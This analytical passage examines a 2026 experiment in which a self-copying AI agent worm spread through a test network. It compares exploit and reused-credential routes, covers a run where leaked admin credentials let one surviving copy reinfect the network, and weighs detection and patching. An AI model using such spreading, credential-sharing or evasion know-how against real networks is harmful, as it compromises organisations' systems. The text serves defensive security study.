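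This helps a single copy, but a password and the machine it opens are often in different places, and a different copy may be attacking each. The copies therefore sent every credential they found to a common store, which the Morris worm did not have. Suppose 20 copies have each found a different password, and one of these opens a particular server. The store raises the chance that a randomly chosen copy has the right password from 5% to 100%.

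The researchers designed the sharing, so it isn't evidence that agents would do it on their own. They also planted the links between machines. Passwords recoverable from three of the machines worked on others, and the test was partly meant to show whether the worm could carry a password from the machine that stored it to one that accepted it. Powell's and Dunagan's graphs are much better evidence of how many such links a real company has.

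### How the routes compared

Once the worm had correctly identified a machine's weakness, credential attacks were less likely to succeed than some other kinds. The worm took control in 72% of cases where the weakness let an ordinary user become an administrator, and in 63% where it was in a network service. The rates for credential attacks, web applications and Windows machines were between 34% and 49%. Guan and colleagues call credential attacks hit-or-miss because the worm could log in only if it had already found the right password, typically on another machine.

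The worm used credentials more than these categories show. The credential category contains only two machines. Three others were also set up to be entered with a reused credential, but Guan and colleagues classified them by the flaw that then gave the worm administrator rights. Those three are in the four-machine category with the 72% success rate.

Guan and colleagues list the planted route into each machine and the worm's attempts and successes against that machine, so we can regroup the results by the credential each machine required. In the table, a machine-run is one machine in one run. There were 33 × 15 = 495 machine-runs, but a set-up error made one machine impossible to exploit in ten runs, which leaves 485.

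| What the planted route required | Machines | Successful attempts | Machine-runs in which the worm took control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reused credential to get in | 5 | 58 of 154 (38%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| A login the researchers supplied | 3 | 28 of 87 (32%) | 28 of 45 (62%) |
| A default or weak password, or a built-in key | 3 | 35 of 81 (43%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |
| A flaw to get in, then a reused credential | 3 | 16 of 136 (12%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |
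| No credential | 19 | 200 of 538 (37%) | 200 of 275 (73%) |
| All machines | 33 | 337 of 996 (34%) | 337 of 485 (69%) |

Most individual attempts failed on the five machines that the worm entered with a reused credential, yet the worm controlled these machines by the end of most runs. Its copies kept trying, and an attempt that failed for lack of a password could succeed days later, after another copy had found the password. These machines received an average of about two attempts per machine-run, the same as the whole network, so the worm didn't succeed there simply by making more attempts.

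The worm did worst on three machines where it had to exploit a web application and then use a recovered password. On two of them, it also had to crack the password from its scrambled form. It took control of those two in 5 of 30 machine-runs. Each extra step was another chance to fail, and web applications were already among this model's weak points.

The figures are enough to show that reused credentials were no worse than other routes when the worm had a week to look for them, but not that they were better. The worm compromised the five machines with reused credentials in 77% of machine-runs and the other 28 in 68%. Results for single machines ranged from one success in 15 runs to 15 in 15, so with only five machines in the group, the nine-point gap could easily come from which machines the researchers happened to put in it.

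The machine-run figures assume that each machine counts as at most one success per run. Guan and colleagues don't state this, but it is probably right, because copies of the worm skipped machines that another copy had already taken, and no machine has more than 15 successes across the 15 runs. The 337 successes also average 22.5 machines a run, slightly below the published average of 23.1. If the data counted many machines twice, their average would be higher than the published one. It is unclear why the total is about ten machines lower than the published average implies.

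For 26 of the 33 machines, the printed success rate is higher than successes divided by attempts. The machine with the EternalBlue flaw, for example, has 8 successes in 30 attempts, which is 27%, but the printed rate is 38%. Guan and colleagues may have left some attempts out of the calculation. Working backwards from the printed rates gives about 42% for the five credential machines and 39% for the whole network, instead of 38% and 34%, so the comparison between them hardly changes.

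The reported overall exploitation rate of 44% also looks too high compared with the 34% in the table. It probably covers only attempts in which the worm had identified the right weakness. That happened 82% of the time, and 44% of 82% is 36%, which is close to the table's figure.

### Machines that needed a login and an exploit

Three machines had one-day vulnerabilities announced in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts against them (61%), compared with 38% for the machines with reused credentials. This looks like good evidence that agents do better with software flaws.

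However, two of the three machines are in both groups, because the worm had to log in to them as an ordinary user with a reused credential before it could use the new flaw to become an administrator. These two machines account for 28 of the 41 successes. The worm succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts (48%) on the remaining one-day machine, which needed no login, and in 20 of 78 (26%) on the two machines that needed a credential and no flaw. Flaws still have the higher success rate, but this comparison covers only three machines.

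In the attacks described earlier, an exploit usually came first and supplied the credentials. Here, the worm first used a stolen login, which let it exploit a flaw it couldn't have used from outside. Owners often give such flaws a lower priority because an attacker needs an account first, but that is a weak reason on a network where many machines accept the same passwords.

The two machines that the worm could take over with only a credential were the closest this experiment came to fully patched computers, since neither had a software flaw on the researchers' list. The worm took control of them in 20 of 30 machine-runs. Patching would not have protected these two, though it might have if the worm had found the passwords on machines that a patch could protect.

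A better model would probably improve the worm's use of exploits and its use of stolen passwords by different amounts. About two-thirds of the failed exploitation attempts were due to faulty attack code, even though the worm had chosen the right flaw and a suitable technique. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and in Air and colleagues' tests they succeeded far more often than older ones. Better code doesn't supply a missing password, so stronger models might shift the balance towards exploits. They might also notice passwords that this model read and overlooked, but Guan and colleagues don't count those, so the size of that effect is unknown.

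### The run with the management passwords

In another run, the researchers accidentally packaged the worm's code with a settings file containing the management credentials they used to set up and administer the test machines. The worm found the credentials, its copies shared them, and it spread rapidly across the network. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the credentials. It sent them out again as it spread, and a second wave of infections followed. Guan and colleagues left this run out of their main results.

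The accident shows that the worm normally spent much of its time working out how to get into each machine. With a login that worked everywhere, it could skip most of that work. An AI worm that takes days to spread through half a network may therefore speed up abruptly if it finds a central credential, and defenders who judged its pace from the first few days could badly overestimate how much time they have left.

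It also shows why stopping copies of a worm is not enough if the stolen credential still works. Suppose a worm has spread through the earlier example network with an administrator account that works on 4,000 machines. If technicians clean every infected machine but one and leave the account active, the last copy can use it to spread to the same machines again. A surviving copy of a worm that relies only on exploits could reinfect far fewer machines, because technicians normally patch a machine when they clean it.

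The run can't show how likely a worm is to find such a credential, because the researchers had in effect given it to the worm. The worm found no management credentials in any of the 15 counted runs, but that is weak evidence about real companies, where administrators log in to machines all day and leave credentials behind.

It is also a single run, and the credentials gave access to the entire test network. A company with separate administrator tiers shouldn't have a credential with that much access on an office PC.

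### What the test network left out

Guan and colleagues gave every machine at least one weakness that the worm could exploit. They installed no antivirus software or other active defences, and every machine could connect to every other. They say this setup tests how well the worm reasons about individual weaknesses, but not how well it would find a few weak machines among many strong ones or avoid being noticed.

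Agee, an outside expert, told Live Science that the work was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". In *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*, Goldman (2026) quotes a similar caution from Jamieson O'Reilly, who runs a company that tests organisations' security by attacking them. O'Reilly had no doubt that AI-driven spread was a real and growing capability, but he thought that monitoring and authentication barriers in a real company could change the outcome dramatically.

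A rough calculation suggests that the worm would spread much more slowly if fewer machines were vulnerable. It made about 66 attempts per run, and about a third succeeded. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness and the worm couldn't tell which, the same 66 attempts would give it about two machines in a week rather than 22. The number could be lower because a worm with fewer copies makes fewer attempts, or higher if the worm learned to recognise hardened machines quickly and move on.

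The experiment probably makes flaws look easier to find than they would be in a well-run company, but it may make credentials look either easier or harder to find. The test network lacked obstacles that a real one would have, such as multi-factor login and accounts that lock after repeated failures. It also had nobody doing a day's work on it, so no administrator logged in to an infected machine and left a new credential there. Dunagan's simulated attacker reached hundreds of machines in a day by using credentials left that way.

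The worm would also have been fairly easy to spot. Guan and colleagues list systematic reuse of credentials across machines among the signs a monitoring system could look for, and they gave the worm no means of hiding. Dan Lahav, the head of Irregular, says in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a republished New York Times article, that AI systems "do weird stuff, and that can trigger security defences". O'Reilly adds that a worm carrying its own model has to move very large files between machines, which creates unusual traffic, although this will help defenders less as models get smaller.

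A worm that takes five days to reach half a network gives organisations time to react only if they are watching for intrusions. The median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for 14 days.

### Whether patching stopped earlier worms

Guan and colleagues write that, unlike their worm, traditional worms "can be stopped by patching the specific vulnerability they exploit".

The contrast works well for WannaCry. Judging by the list of planted weaknesses, a worm with only EternalBlue could have infected just one of the 33 machines. (The AI worm took that machine in 8 of 15 runs, so WannaCry might well have beaten it there and then had nowhere else to go.)

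Patching alone was not enough to stop NotPetya. In an analysis dated the day of the outbreak, Microsoft (2017) said patched machines were safe from "this particular spreading mechanism", meaning the exploits, but warned that the worm could also spread with stolen credentials. It did so at an organisation Microsoft later described, where 97% of machines had the patch. Even complete patching wouldn't have stopped the worm if the M.E.Doc update had delivered it to a computer with an administrator logged on.

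Credential theft had already made patching insufficient by 2017, without any need for an AI agent. The AI worm's new ability is to use many different weaknesses that its author didn't choose in advance.

Whether patching stops a worm that has both exploits and credentials depends on how well it spreads with credentials alone. If each infected machine infects an average of 0.7 others that only an exploit can open and 0.6 that accept a stolen login, the reproduction number is 1.3 and the outbreak grows. Patching everything reduces it to 0.6, and the outbreak dies out even though the credentials still work. If stolen logins instead accounted for 1.2 infections per machine, patching would reduce the total from 1.9 to 1.2 and the worm would keep spreading. NotPetya could evidently keep spreading with credentials alone at the organisation Microsoft describes.

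Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, uses invented numbers to work through a related case with two classes of AI agents. Neither class would pass on enough infections within itself to sustain an outbreak, but each also infects the other, so the combined reproduction number is 1.09. Isolating the agents and limiting what persists on them lowers that to 0.38. Measuring each route or class of machine separately can therefore make a network look safe when it isn't.

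Guan and colleagues' data can be used to estimate roughly how much patching would have limited their worm. On 15 of the 33 machines, the planted route included a published software flaw. The other 18 had reused or default passwords, badly set permissions, or weaknesses in custom-built applications, none of which a vendor's patch would have fixed. The worm took over machines in this second group 178 times across all runs, or about 12 per run. If it had still taken them over at that rate with the other 15 patched, the average outbreak would have fallen by nearly half, from 22.5 machines to 12.

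The real reduction could have been larger, since some of the credentials and working copies the worm relied on may have come from the 15 machines. It could also have been smaller, because on at least three of those machines a patch would have denied the worm administrator rights but left the stolen login working. Guan and colleagues note that the worm doesn't strictly need administrator rights to copy itself.
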